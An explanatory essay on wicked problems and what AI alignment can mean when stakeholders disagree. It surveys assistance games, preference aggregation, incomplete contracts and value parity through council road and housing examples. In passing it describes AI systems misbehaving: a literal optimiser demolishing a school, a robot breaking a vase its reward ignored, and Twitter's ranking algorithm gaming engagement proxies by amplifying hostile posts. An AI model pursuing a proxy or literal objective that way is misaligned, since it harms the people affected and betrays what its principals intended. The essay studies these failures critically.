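# AI Advice on Wicked Problems: What Alignment Means When People Disagree About What the Problem Is

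## What a wicked problem is

A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, no rule for when to stop working on it, and no solution that is true or false. Most examples come from public policy, such as where to route a freeway, how to reduce street crime, and what to do about poverty. The standard account is *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), by Horst Rittel, a professor of the science of design, and Melvin Webber, a professor of city planning, both at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper lists ten properties of such problems and argues that methods borrowed from science and engineering would fail on them.

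Wicked problems now come up in discussions of AI because most AI methods need a goal that someone can state in advance. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, argues that this assumption fails in areas such as climate policy, conservation and poverty reduction, where people disagree about the goal itself. Anyone who asks an AI system what to do about housing or a pandemic faces the same difficulty.

### The revolt against the planners

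The 1973 paper grew out of a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Boston in December 1969. By then Americans were fighting professional planners in court, in the streets and in election campaigns over urban renewal schemes, highway routes, school programmes and the conduct of the police. Rittel and Webber found the timing of this opposition odd, since the social professions were only just becoming good at their jobs.

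Their explanation starts with the problems the professions had already solved. Engineers and health officials had paved the streets, piped in clean water, built sewers and almost eliminated the most feared diseases. Nearly everyone agreed on what was wrong, so the public could leave the work to technicians and judge them on efficiency, meaning how few resources they used for a given task. By the 1960s the remaining problems were more stubborn, and people had begun to ask who gained and who lost, which efficiency doesn't measure.

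American officials and analysts responded by trying to identify goals. In a 1960 RAND Corporation publication, Charles Hitch urged analysts to examine their objectives as critically as their models, and President Eisenhower's Commission on National Goals issued its report the same year. Later efforts included PPBS, a budgeting method that required agencies to specify the outcomes they wanted, and social indicators, statistics used in place of statements of desired conditions. Rittel and Webber reported only a few small successes in civilian agencies.

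A vision of an ideal planning system lay behind all this. The system would continuously search out goals, identify problems, forecast outside changes, invent strategies, simulate their consequences, evaluate the results, monitor the public's condition and feed the errors back for correction. Rittel and Webber thought nobody could build it and doubted that anybody should, partly because theory was too weak for decent forecasting and human intelligence was too limited for the task. More capable machines could ease both limits. But they also held that a public with many conflicting aims has no single aim for such a system to pursue, and better forecasting does not supply one.

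### Tame and wicked

Rittel and Webber called the problems that scientists and engineers usually work on "tame". Their examples are solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound, and forcing checkmate in five moves. In each case the task is clear, and so is whether someone has completed it. A tame problem can still be hard. An equation that mathematicians have failed to solve for a century is tame because they will recognise a solution when they see one. Pérez-Ortiz gives the engineering example of orienting a wind farm's turbines to get the most energy. The objective is clear, the system has stable boundaries, and the operators can measure success directly.

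Wicked problems lack these features. Rittel and Webber count "nearly all public policy issues" as wicked, even the adjustment of a tax rate. By "wicked" they meant malignant or tricky, and they did not mean to imply malice. In their view, people never solve social problems but re-solve them over and over by political judgment.

They introduced the contrast as a "cartoon", which is a fair description. The paper argues from examples, without a survey of planning projects or an experiment, and its examples of tame problems are very clear-cut. Critics have disputed whether the concept is sound, and *Problematizing ‘wickedness’* rejects it on philosophical and practical grounds. The ten properties still deserve a close reading because they are separate claims that differ considerably in strength.

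### Stating the problem

The first property is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, and most of the others depend on it. Someone can write down everything a competent solver needs to know about a tame problem, but the information needed for a wicked one varies with the solution the planner has in mind.

Suppose that poverty means low income. The cause might be a weak regional economy or a lack of skills among workers. If it is a lack of skills, the problem also includes the schools, and somebody has to say what is wrong with them. If the cause is poor physical or mental health, the problem includes the health services. Each diagnosis is already a proposal. Saying that poor mental health services are part of the problem amounts to proposing better ones, and saying that those services lack community centres amounts to proposing that some be built. Rittel and Webber's central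 claim is that "to find the problem is thus the same thing as finding the solution".

Systems engineers were taught to understand the mission, gather information, analyse it, and then work out a solution. If Rittel and Webber are right, this order fails on a wicked problem, because nobody knows which information to gather without some idea of the solution. They wanted planners to argue instead, so that a picture of both the problem and the solution would emerge as the participants criticised each other's judgments.

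Rittel and Webber applied the same point to optimisation, where it bears directly on AI. Optimising means choosing an option *x* from a set *X*, within certain constraints, to make a measure of performance *f*(*x*) as large as possible. A computer can make the choice once somebody has supplied *X*, the constraints and *f*. Rittel and Webber wrote that supplying these "is the wicked part of the problem" and very likely matters more than the search that follows.

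A hypothetical freeway shows why. Let *X* be a list of possible routes and let *f* count the minutes that drivers save. The model will pick a route, perhaps one through a dense, poor district where land is cheap. If we subtract a penalty from *f* for every home demolished, the model may pick another. The right size for the penalty depends on how much homes are worth relative to minutes saved, and drivers and residents will disagree about that. And if *X* contains only freeways, the model cannot choose a new bus line, however good it is. Even if the search is flawless, the choice of *X* and *f* has decided most of the dispute between drivers and residents before the search begins.

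The sixth property extends this worry about *X*. Chess has a finite set of rules that covers every situation, but nobody has a list of the permissible moves against street crime. Rittel and Webber listed some candidates, several of them deliberately absurd: disarm the police, repeal the laws that make certain acts crimes, shoot all criminals, give free loot to would-be thieves. Planners have no criterion for proving that they have considered every option, so they have to judge whether to keep looking and which options to take seriously.

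Street crime also illustrates the ninth property, that people can explain the same problem in many ways and that the explanation they choose determines the remedy. They can blame crime on too few police, too many police, inadequate laws, a lack of opportunity or too many guns. Scientists are supposed to narrow such a list by rejecting any hypothesis whose predicted effect does not occur under the specified conditions. Rittel and Webber imagined a city that blames crime on a shortage of police and hires more. In the following years arrests rise, and offences also rise, at slightly less than the rate of economic growth. Defenders of the policy can reply that crime would have grown faster without the new officers, that an unusual influx of criminals spoiled the result, or that the effect needs more time. They can also cite the arrests as evidence of success. Rittel and Webber concluded that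 the choice of explanation is "arbitrary in the logical sense" and that the analyst's world view influences it most.

The example doesn't fully support that conclusion. Whether crime would have grown faster without the extra police is a question of fact, and a comparison with similar cities could help answer it. Rittel and Webber would have replied that no two cities are similar enough and that nobody can run the experiment properly. But even a perfect comparison wouldn't settle whether the city should count arrests or offences, and their case is much stronger on that point.

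The eighth property, the last in this group, is that every wicked problem can be a symptom of another one. Crime in the streets may be a symptom of poverty, or of permissiveness, or of wealth. A broad formulation is hard to act on, and a narrow one risks treating the symptom. Rittel and Webber saw no natural level at which to define a problem, and noticed that people inside an organisation tend to place it below their own level. A police chief asked what is wrong with the police will probably ask for better hardware. They thought small improvements could even do harm. Their example was computerising an administrative process, which cuts costs and makes the work easier but also entrenches the existing pattern of organisation and makes later change more expensive. The people who control the information may also use their new power to block reform.

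### Stopping, testing and judging

The second property is that wicked problems have no stopping rule, unlike an equation, where the solver knows when the job is done. This follows from the first property. If solving the problem is the same process as understanding it, and no criterion marks sufficient understanding, a planner can always do a little better by working a little longer. Planners stop for reasons external to the problem, such as running out of time or money.

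The fourth property of wicked problems is that their solutions have no immediate or ultimate test, so planners can never find out for certain whether they chose well. A chess player can check a proposed mate on the spot, and the few people who care about the puzzle control the test completely. A policy, however, has consequences that spread for years through the lives of people the planner has never heard of. A plan that looks good after one year may have harmful effects in the tenth that outweigh all its benefits. This matters for builders of AI systems because training and evaluation both depend on some signal of success. Pérez-Ortiz lists the absence of an agreed success metric among the features of wicked problems that standard machine learning handles badly.

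The third property is that judgments of a solution depend on values. Chemists can check one another's structural formulas against criteria they all accept. Many people may be equally entitled to judge a plan for a neighbourhood, but none of them has the authority to set the criteria. They will call the plan good or bad, better or worse than another, or good enough, and their verdicts will vary with their interests and ideology.

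On Rittel and Webber's account, people can still argue that one plan is better than another and support that judgment with reasons. But they denied that there was a shared, impersonal procedure for settling the argument. Economists had hoped to find one in a social welfare function, a formula that would rank the possible states of a society from worse to better. Rittel and Webber answered that social science had failed to find such a formula, and that a very diverse society might have no objective and non-partisan measure of its welfare. The usual fallback was to treat the sum of individual choices as the public good. They had seen from air pollution that this can go wrong, since people's separate decisions may produce air that nobody wants to breathe.

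### One attempt

The last three properties concern acting on a wicked problem. A city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then remove it without consequence, the way a chess player can lose a game without affecting the next one (the fifth property). By the time the planners learn anything, the money has been spent and many people have moved. Pupils taught an experimental curriculum carry its effects into adult life, and each attempt to undo a bad decision creates further wicked problems. Machine learning often proceeds by trial and error, in simulation or on low-stakes, reversible tasks, so Pérez-Ortiz counts the lack of a safe way to explore among the main obstacles. She adds that several branches of AI research, such as those on risk-sensitive learning and conflicting objectives, already address parts of the difficulty.

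The seventh property of wicked problems is that each one is "essentially unique", so past cases help less than they seem to. A city planning a subway may look a lot like San Francisco but have commuters who behave differently, and that one difference may outweigh all the similarities. Rittel and Webber described part of the planner's art as "not knowing too early which type of solution to apply". The argument is modest, since it rests on what might be true of the next case, and a planner can accept it and still learn a good deal from San Francisco. It does count against copying a solution without checking that it fits, which is a temptation for any advisor, human or machine, that has absorbed a large number of earlier cases.

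The tenth property is that the planner has no right to be wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper had described science as offering hypotheses for others to refute, and scientists do not blame a colleague whose hypothesis later fails. Planners are blamed for their mistakes, because those mistakes affect the people who live in the places they are trying to improve. The Covid-19 pandemic put governments everywhere in this position at once, and *The Corona crisis* (Schiefloe, 2020) found that the pandemic matched the main characteristics of a wicked problem.

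Climate change is the leading example of a "super wicked" problem. *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012) defines these as wicked problems with four additional features: time is running out, the people trying to solve the problem also cause it, the central authority needed to deal with it is weak or missing, and policy discounts the future irrationally.

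### Taming the growl

The term appeared in print six years before Rittel and Webber's paper. C. West Churchman, a systems theorist at Berkeley, heard Rittel use it in a seminar and wrote a two-page guest editorial about it, *Wicked Problems* (1967), for the journal *Management Science*. Raisio, Puustinen and Vartiainen (2018) identify the editorial as the first reference to wicked problems in the academic literature. Churchman was less interested in defining such problems than in what experts do to their clients when they claim to have dealt with one.

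Churchman was criticizing his own field, operations research, which uses mathematical models to find efficient decisions. Its practitioners would solve one piece of a wicked problem and leave the rest to a manager. Churchman wrote that this only "tames the growl", so the problem no longer shows its teeth before it bites. Because the manager may then mistake a dangerous problem for a safe one, Churchman concluded that anyone who tames part of a wicked problem, but not the whole, does wrong.

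Churchman knew how this would sound to colleagues whose teachers had told them to work only on feasible problems. He also considered the obvious defence of honestly telling the manager that the analysis covers only part of the problem. He doubted that this was enough, because a large computer program and months of expensive data collection make the analysis look complete, and a verbal caveat does little to change that impression. He offered no evidence for this and called it a "sneaking suspicion". He ended by asking the profession whether informing the client means protecting oneself legally or reaching a real shared understanding of what the analysis left out.

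Taken literally, his rule would forbid almost all specialist work, since nobody ever tames the whole problem. Rittel and Webber's version is easier to follow. They objected to treating a wicked problem as a tame one, to taming it prematurely, and to refusing to recognise its wickedness. This allows an analyst to solve a part at the right moment, if the client understands what remains unsolved.

### Where AI comes in

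An AI advisor is an AI system that informs, analyses or recommends while people keep the formal decision. For example, a planning office might ask one about a landowner's request for an exception to the zoning rules. Allowing the building would add affordable housing, while refusing it would preserve the neighbourhood. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) includes a case like this in its tests of language models.

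A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people care about. Social media companies have used clicks, shares and viewing time as a proxy for what users want. Pérez-Ortiz cites an audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm, which was doing well by its own measure. The audit found that the algorithm amplified hostile and emotionally charged posts, and that users did not prefer the political content it selected for them.

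An AI system is aligned if it acts as the people it serves intend or would endorse, though researchers disagree on the details. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that much current safety research uses the simple formula "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". But *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes intentions from instructions, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have approved of. These are nearly the same for a chess puzzle, but they differ in the zoning case, where the planning office, the landowner and the neighbours may also each intend something different.

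There are four main positions on what an aligned advisor should do in a case like that. It could optimise a stated measure, finding the decision that scores best on a quantity the office names, such as affordable homes added per year. It could lay out rival framings, which are statements of what the problem is, what causes it and what would count as improvement. The office would then see the case as a housing shortage, as a threat to a settled community and perhaps as a question of property rights. It could defer to a public process, such as a hearing or a council vote, and only assist that process. Or it could recommend whether to grant the exception and give its reasons.

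## What alignment can mean when people disagree about the problem

Suppose a council asks an AI advisor what to do about a congested road through a residential district. Drivers want shorter journeys, while residents along the road want less noise and a safer street for their children. Researchers have proposed at least five things that "aligned" could mean for the advisor, and each assumes that someone has already settled part of the dispute.

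### Five definitions

On the simplest definition, an aligned system does what its user tells it. The usual worry is that it will be too literal. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* illustrates this with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Similarly, a council that asks for the shortest average journey time might get a plan to demolish a school. A system that interpreted the request sensibly would avoid this, but it would still be relying on the council's decision that journey time is the problem, which the people who live along the road never agreed to.

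A system could instead follow the user's intention, including what the instruction left unsaid, such as sparing the school. This works well when one person has one purpose, but a council can act without a shared purpose. Five of nine members may vote for a traffic study, two because they want the road widened, two because they hope the study will delay the widening, and one in exchange for a vote on something else. Their request is valid, but there is no shared intention for the advisor to follow.

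A third definition relies on people's preferences, which a system can infer from their choices. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* raises a technical objection, that many different aims would explain the same behaviour, and a moral one, that people adapt their wants to what they have. Residents who have never had work within walking distance may not think to ask for it. The advisor could ask what people would prefer if they were informed and reasoned well. That would remove some mistakes but not every conflict, because (as Hume held) full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal. Someone also has to decide whose preferences count. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user, which here is the council, or other people as well.

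Preferences have a further weakness when people disagree about the problem. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) points out that preferences depend on our current understanding of the options. If the council polls residents on three schemes, it learns only how they rank those three.

The fourth definition has the system serve people's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them. People disagree less about this than about most moral questions, since nearly everyone includes health, security, shelter and education. But interests can conflict. A wider road may help a commuter get to work but worsen the air a child breathes. The advisor needs one principle for weighing such interests against each other and another for deciding whether to count people who have not yet moved to the district.

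Under the fifth definition, the system follows norms or values that the individual or the society endorses. These can include rights, which the other definitions tend to leave out, and they can limit what a majority may do to the people beside the road. The advisor still needs a way to identify those norms and who gets to choose them.

### The assistance game

An advisor often has to act before it knows what people want. The standard formal treatment is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. A parameter *θ* represents the human's aims. The human knows *θ*, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over a set Θ of possible values, and both know this distribution. At each step, they observe the state of the world and each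 other's actions. Because they share a reward, the robot gains by learning *θ* and the human gains by teaching it to the robot.

Their example is a user who wants office supplies. Her reward for *p* paperclips and *q* staples is *θp* + (1 − *θ*)*q*. She can make two items, and then the robot can make either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. A robot that took this at face value would make ninety more, worth 46.8, although fifty of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one paperclip and one staple, giving up 0.04, if the robot infers that she has little preference and makes fifty of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, acting as though the robot were absent is a poor way to teach it.

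The council's problem has the same form. Suppose its engineers give each of three options a score out of ten for speed and another for the quality of the neighbourhood. Let *w* be the weight on speed, between 0 and 1. An option's total is *w* times its speed score plus (1 − *w*) times its neighbourhood score.

| Option | Speed | Neighbourhood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the road | 9 | 2 | 2 + 7*w* |
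| Bus lane | 5 | 7 | 7 − 2*w* |
| Do nothing | 2 | 9 | 9 − 7*w* |

Doing nothing wins when *w* is below 0.4. The bus lane wins between 0.4 and 5/9 (about 0.56), and widening wins above that.

Suppose the advisor initially considers *w* equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The average is 0.5, at which the bus lane scores 6 and the other two options score 5.5 each. The advisor asks the council to choose between widening the road and doing nothing, and the council chooses widening. To learn from this answer, the advisor needs a model of how people choose. A common one, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes. It multiplies each option's score by a constant (here 1) and makes the probability of choosing that option proportional to the exponential of the result. Under this model, a council with a *w* of 0.7 would choose widening 94 per cent of the time, and one with a *w* of 0.3 would do so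 6 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of the three weights become about 4, 33 and 63 per cent. The average rises to 0.62, at which widening scores 6.3 and the bus lane 5.8, so the advisor now favours widening.

When people disagree only about how much speed is worth, this is better than letting an engineer pick *w*. The uncertainty also makes the system easier to correct. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that a robot that is unsure of the human's aims can treat the human's attempt to switch it off as evidence about those aims, which gives it a reason to let them do it.

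### A framing outside the list

Now a resident tells the council that traffic is not the problem. The resident says that people drive along the road because the jobs are on the other side of the city, and that the council should let employers build near the estate.

No value of *w* expresses what she said, because every value describes a trade between speed and neighbourhood. Adding her remedy to the table as a new row is not enough. If the engineers give it 3 for speed and 5 for neighbourhood, its total is 5 − 2*w*, which is always two points behind the bus lane. The table also needs a column for access to jobs, and a person had to add both the row and the column. Suppose her remedy scores 9 for access to jobs, the bus lane 4, widening 3 and doing nothing 1, and that the council cares equally about speed and neighbourhood. Her remedy, which could not win at any value of *w* before, is now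 the best option once access to jobs gets more than two sevenths of the total weight.

A larger set of possible aims does not change this by itself. Earlier studies of assistance games mostly used about ten possible reward parameters or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) raised the number to about 10<sup>400</sup>, but the designers still defined the space in advance. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) likewise assumes that the human knows the objective and that both players share a starting distribution over it. Pérez-Ortiz includes this assumption, which he calls "closed-world formulations", in a list of AI assumptions that wicked problems violate.

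The advisor may also draw the wrong conclusion from the resident's objection. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther away from her. The robot cannot represent that wish, so it takes the push as evidence about something it can represent and changes its behaviour in ways she never intended. Similarly, if a resident votes against widening for a reason the advisor cannot represent, the advisor will take her for somebody with a low *w*, who loves quiet streets.

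*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) offers a partial remedy. Most such systems estimate which of their hypotheses is correct, and the paper proposes that they also measure how well any of those hypotheses explains what the person did. If none explains it well, the robot should learn less from that behaviour. A resident who rejects all three schemes would be a case like this, since every value of *w* favours at least one of them. The advisor could then tell the council that its table leaves something out, though it could not identify what.

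### A longer list

Researchers who favour the preference-based approach can reply that the list can stay open. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, and its co-authors include Hadfield-Menell, who helped define the original game. The paper replaces the single fixed parameter with a set of goals in ordinary language, which can grow and shrink during a conversation. A shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", refines it to a vanilla cake for twelve, and adds "no dairy" when the assistant asks a question. A language model proposes candidate goals, including some the shopper has not stated, drops the unlikely ones and ranks the rest by comparing them in pairs.

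At least one version of the method matched or beat systems without explicit goals in grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, with other language models playing the users. A smaller experiment is more relevant to the road. Ma and colleagues used thirty multiple-choice questions to test how well several methods picked the right answer from a list of candidates. When the list always included the right answer, pairwise ranking picked it every time. When the system had to generate the candidates itself, the same method succeeded a third of the time and did no better than the simpler ones. The hard part was getting the right hypothesis onto the list. The experiment used small models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, and stronger ones would probably propose better candidates. A good language model might well mention distance to jobs before any resident did.

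So the reply answers the narrow objection, because a system can represent framings that its designers never listed and suggest some that the council never considered. It is less clear how the system should then use them. In the open-ended game, the reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies. This works for a cake, because "vanilla" and "no dairy" belong to one shopper and do not conflict. In the road case, the driver's goal and the resident's may conflict, and counting goals gives each the same weight. The count can also change with the wording. If the drivers' complaint is listed as two goals, "shorter journeys" and "fewer delays", it counts twice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested in 2016 that it would be interesting to extend the game to a group whose members have competing aims. Ma and colleagues' users are single simulated people, so we can't tell from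 their results how the method would handle a disagreement between people.

### Contracts with gaps

Another response is to accept that the stated objective will always leave things out, and to ask what should fill the gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that people can rarely write one, because they can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. For example, a promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 seems complete, but it leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Sometimes people leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate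 or let a court decide.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward mentions only boxes. A human worker with an equally brief contract would walk around the vase. She knows that custom and law add implied terms to the contract, and that other people will blame her or charge her if she ignores them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system will need a similar ability to work out what the surrounding community would condemn. They oppose programming in one community's norms because norms vary too much with the situation. Delivering urgent medical supplies, for example, would matter more than protecting an ordinary vase, but if the vase is sacred, even the patients may want it left alone.

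This account suits a wicked problem better than the assistance game does, because it treats the council's first request as provisional. The resident has raised something the council did not foresee when it made the request, and the natural response is to renegotiate. But in economic models, the first contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the second, and the first framing of a problem may constrain later discussion in the same way. A council that has already paid for a traffic model will probably discuss jobs as an amendment to a traffic plan.

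But the vase is an easy case because almost everyone agrees that workers should not break vases, so the worker can consult an existing norm. The advisor has no implied term to settle whether the road is a traffic problem or an employment problem, because the community disagrees about that very question. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that people take doubtful cases to an institution such as a court. They also cite results in welfare economics suggesting that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest on individual preferences alone. Somebody has to make a collective judgment about which values to pursue, and the outcome will then be misaligned with some people's values. Their argument therefore gives the advisor a good reason to keep its objective open and look outside it, but leaves much to be decided by whatever institution the advisor finds there.

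### Options on a par

Even if everyone accepted the same list of options and criteria, there might be no correct way to weight the criteria. In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) argues that AI design wrongly assumes that if two options are comparable, the first must be better than the second, worse, or equally good. She adds a fourth possibility, that they are "on a par", meaning that they have roughly the same overall value but are good in very different ways, and neither is better.

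Her argument relies on small improvements. Suppose that neither a career in philosophy nor one in computer science seems better than the other. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in one would make it the better choice. Often it doesn't, so they were not equal. The table for the road cannot represent this. When *w* is exactly 0.4, the bus lane and doing nothing tie at 6.2, and a single extra tree beside the bus lane would break the tie. A council that saw the two as on a par would find the choice just as hard with the tree added.

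A defender of the assistance game will say that the council is merely unsure of its own *w*. Chang answers with cases in which ignorance seems to play no part. You can taste two teas, judge that neither is nicer, and judge the same after someone slightly improves one, even though you are the authority on what tastes good to you. I think this example is weaker than she needs, since people can be unsure even of their own tastes. Chang also rejects the idea that hard cases are just vague. We can settle how to apply a vague concept by decree or by tossing a coin, but nobody thinks a court should toss a coin to decide where to place a foster child.

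 The foster child is harder to explain away.

When options are on a par, Chang thinks people can settle the choice by committing to one of them, which gives them a reason they did not have before. She imagines a hiring algorithm that finds two candidates on a par, one more productive and the other a more creative colleague. The algorithm reports a hard case to the hiring committee. If the committee commits to productivity, the algorithm adjusts the criterion just enough to put the more productive candidate ahead and applies the change to later cases. Predicting what the committee would have chosen cannot replace this step, because the new reason exists only if somebody makes the commitment. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) applies Chang's earlier work to building AI systems, where words such as "privacy" and "security" can become unclear once a system operates at scale. It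 proposes that developers resolve such cases through commitments during development.

For the council, parity means that the advisor should sometimes report that the scores do not settle the matter, and leave the choice to people who are accountable for it. But a hiring committee can commit a firm more easily than a council can commit a divided district, since five councillors can commit themselves to speed without the people beside the road doing so. Parity also applies only to options that somebody has already listed and judged by agreed criteria. The resident's complaint belongs to what Chang treats as a separate problem, finding criteria that capture the purpose. On this problem, Chang follows Aristotle, who thought that nobody can list in advance everything that may matter, so people need practical judgment in the particular case.

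### Would people agree in the end?

Some accounts of alignment are based on what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, rather than on their present, conflicting views. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which applies the idea to humanity as a whole. If everyone would eventually agree, the advisor could aim for what they would agree on.

Better information might well settle part of the dispute over the road. The resident has made a factual claim about why people drive, and a survey of where the drivers are going would test it. If most of them are passing through from other towns, that would count against her diagnosis. But the council would still have to decide how much quiet a shorter journey is worth. If Chang is right, even someone who knew everything could find two options on a par. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan,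 Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that people's values can change without any gain in information, for instance when they take up a new way of life, and that the later values are then no more rational than the earlier ones. An advisor should look for convergence issue by issue. If it assumed convergence, it would have an excuse to discount the resident as someone who will eventually change her mind.

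Adding up preferences does not avoid the difficulty, although a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi appears to show that it can. Under the theorem, if every person's preferences fit a utility function *U*<sub>*i*</sub>, the AI system's do too, and the system follows any preference that everyone shares, then the system's utility must be a weighted sum, *w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*U*<sub>*n*</sub>. The theorem does not supply the weights, so the council would be arguing about *w* again, this time with one weight for each resident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a person who cannot rank some pairs of options has no such function to add. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for allowing incomplete preferences, starting from a version of the assistance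 game that assumes complete ones.

Developers still aggregate preferences in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model on their judgments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a proof that pooling many people's comparisons this way is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in every voter's ranking. Under that rule, adding a losing option can change the winner, so the result can depend on who chose the options. The judgments also date from when they were collected, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that the model keeps optimising for them while its users and the world change.

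### Alignment with a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single numerical reward is a reasonable way to represent preferences in tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. Beyond such tasks, they argue, preferences are the wrong thing to aim at, because people construct them from reasons and values as they go. If a system has only the information that the resident dislikes the bus lane, and not her reason, it cannot predict what she would think of a fourth scheme.

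Their alternative is to align an AI system with the norms of its social role. A good assistant recognises that some choices are hard and helps the person make an informed one, without presuming to know what the person values or which option is best. It also respects people other than its user. When the resident speaks, the council's advisor can explain that her objection is not in the table, show what would change if the council added it, and ask whether the council wants to reopen the question. It should not reopen the question on its own authority, even if it has correctly guessed that most residents would like it to. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* treats a mandate as more than an inferred preference.

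Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on the standards for the advisor's role. People who cannot agree about a road can still agree on some standards for its advisor. They might agree that the advisor must not invent traffic figures as readily as opposing sides in a lawsuit agree that the judge should not take bribes.

They will find it harder to agree on what the advisor should do with the figures. A driver may think a good advisor finds the fastest scheme the council can afford. The resident wants it to present her account of the problem alongside the engineers'. One councillor wants it to say nothing that might prejudice the public hearing, and another wants to know which scheme it would choose. These are the four positions on what an aligned advisor should do, and anyone who defines alignment by the advisor's role still has to choose among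 them.

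## The case for optimising a stated measure

An advisor can optimise a stated measure only after its client has written down what counts as a good outcome and how much each part matters. Rittel and Webber thought writing this down was the wicked part of the problem, and defenders of the approach can agree. Whoever decides will have to weigh homes against parks, or lives against money, even if nobody states the weights, so the defenders would rather have them stated.

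### Putting the weights on paper

Any way of choosing between options favours somebody, but it is much harder to show whom when the judgment is unstated. Suppose a city owns an empty site and its planning committee, after a long discussion, chooses a park over housing. Families waiting for homes may suspect that the committee listened mainly to the neighbours, but they have no stated trade-off to challenge. If the committee had published a rule that a hectare of park is worth eighty homes, the families could ask how it chose that figure, propose another, and vote against the councillors who defended it.

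Cost-benefit analysis does this weighing in money. The analyst lists the people a project affects, estimates the effects on them each year, converts these into money, and compares total benefits with total costs. For things without a market price, such as living near a park, the analyst estimates what people would pay, for example by comparing the prices of similar houses near a park and far from one. Decision analysis, a related method, takes the weights from the decision-maker. The analyst asks the committee how many homes it would give up for another hectare of park, and points out any contradictions in the answers.

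Stating the measure opens even technical assumptions to challenge. Analysts usually discount future effects, counting them for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, $1,000 of flood damage in fifty years counts as about $228 today. At 1 per cent, it counts as about $608. Someone who thinks the city is neglecting future generations can find the rate in the analysis and dispute it.

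Refusing to measure also harms people. Say a health authority can afford only one of two screening programmes, one that would prevent eight deaths a year and one that would prevent two. If the authority declines to compare them because it believes nobody should put a number on a life, and funds the second because its supporters are better organised, six more people die each year. Nobody will ever know who those people are, so they cannot speak at a hearing or sign a petition. Defenders of measurement think fairness requires counting them.

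Critics answer that money is a biased unit. Rich people can pay more for a park, so their wishes weigh more. A project can also pass the test when the winners gain more than the losers lose, even if nobody compensates the losers. Analysts can adjust for income and report each group's gains and losses separately. They may not do so unless somebody insists, but because the measure is stated, critics can at least see which changes to ask for.

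The argument for a stated measure is stronger when the advisor is an AI system. Voters can question and remove a councillor who decides on instinct, but they can't vote out an AI system that a city asks for its overall judgment of a site. The system's explanation may also not match the process that produced its answer, so a published formula is easier to check.

### Totals, trade-offs and futures

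The simplest formula is a weighted sum, like the one for the congested road. For the empty site, let *v* be the number of homes that a hectare of park is worth.

| Plan | Homes | Park (hectares) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Mixed | 200 | 2 | 200 + 2*v* |
| Cottages | 150 | 1 | 150 + *v* |
| Park | 0 | 5 | 5*v* |

The towers score highest when *v* is below 80, and the park does when it is above 80. The mixed plan never scores highest, and even at 80, where the towers and the park tie at 400, it scores only 360. Yet it may be the plan that most people in the city could live with. A weighted sum can fail to select a compromise like this whatever the weights are.

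The Pareto set contains the options that cannot be improved on one criterion without loss on another. The analyst can discard the cottages without a value for *v*, because the mixed plan has more homes and more park. The committee then chooses among the other three options, knowing the trade-offs. *Rival framings* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2017), a study of reservoirs in Vietnam, prefers this method to a single economic total and warns that one objective may unexpectedly dominate such a total. It would add economic estimates afterwards, to help people choose among the surviving options. The drawback is that with many criteria almost every option survives, which leaves the committee with a long list.

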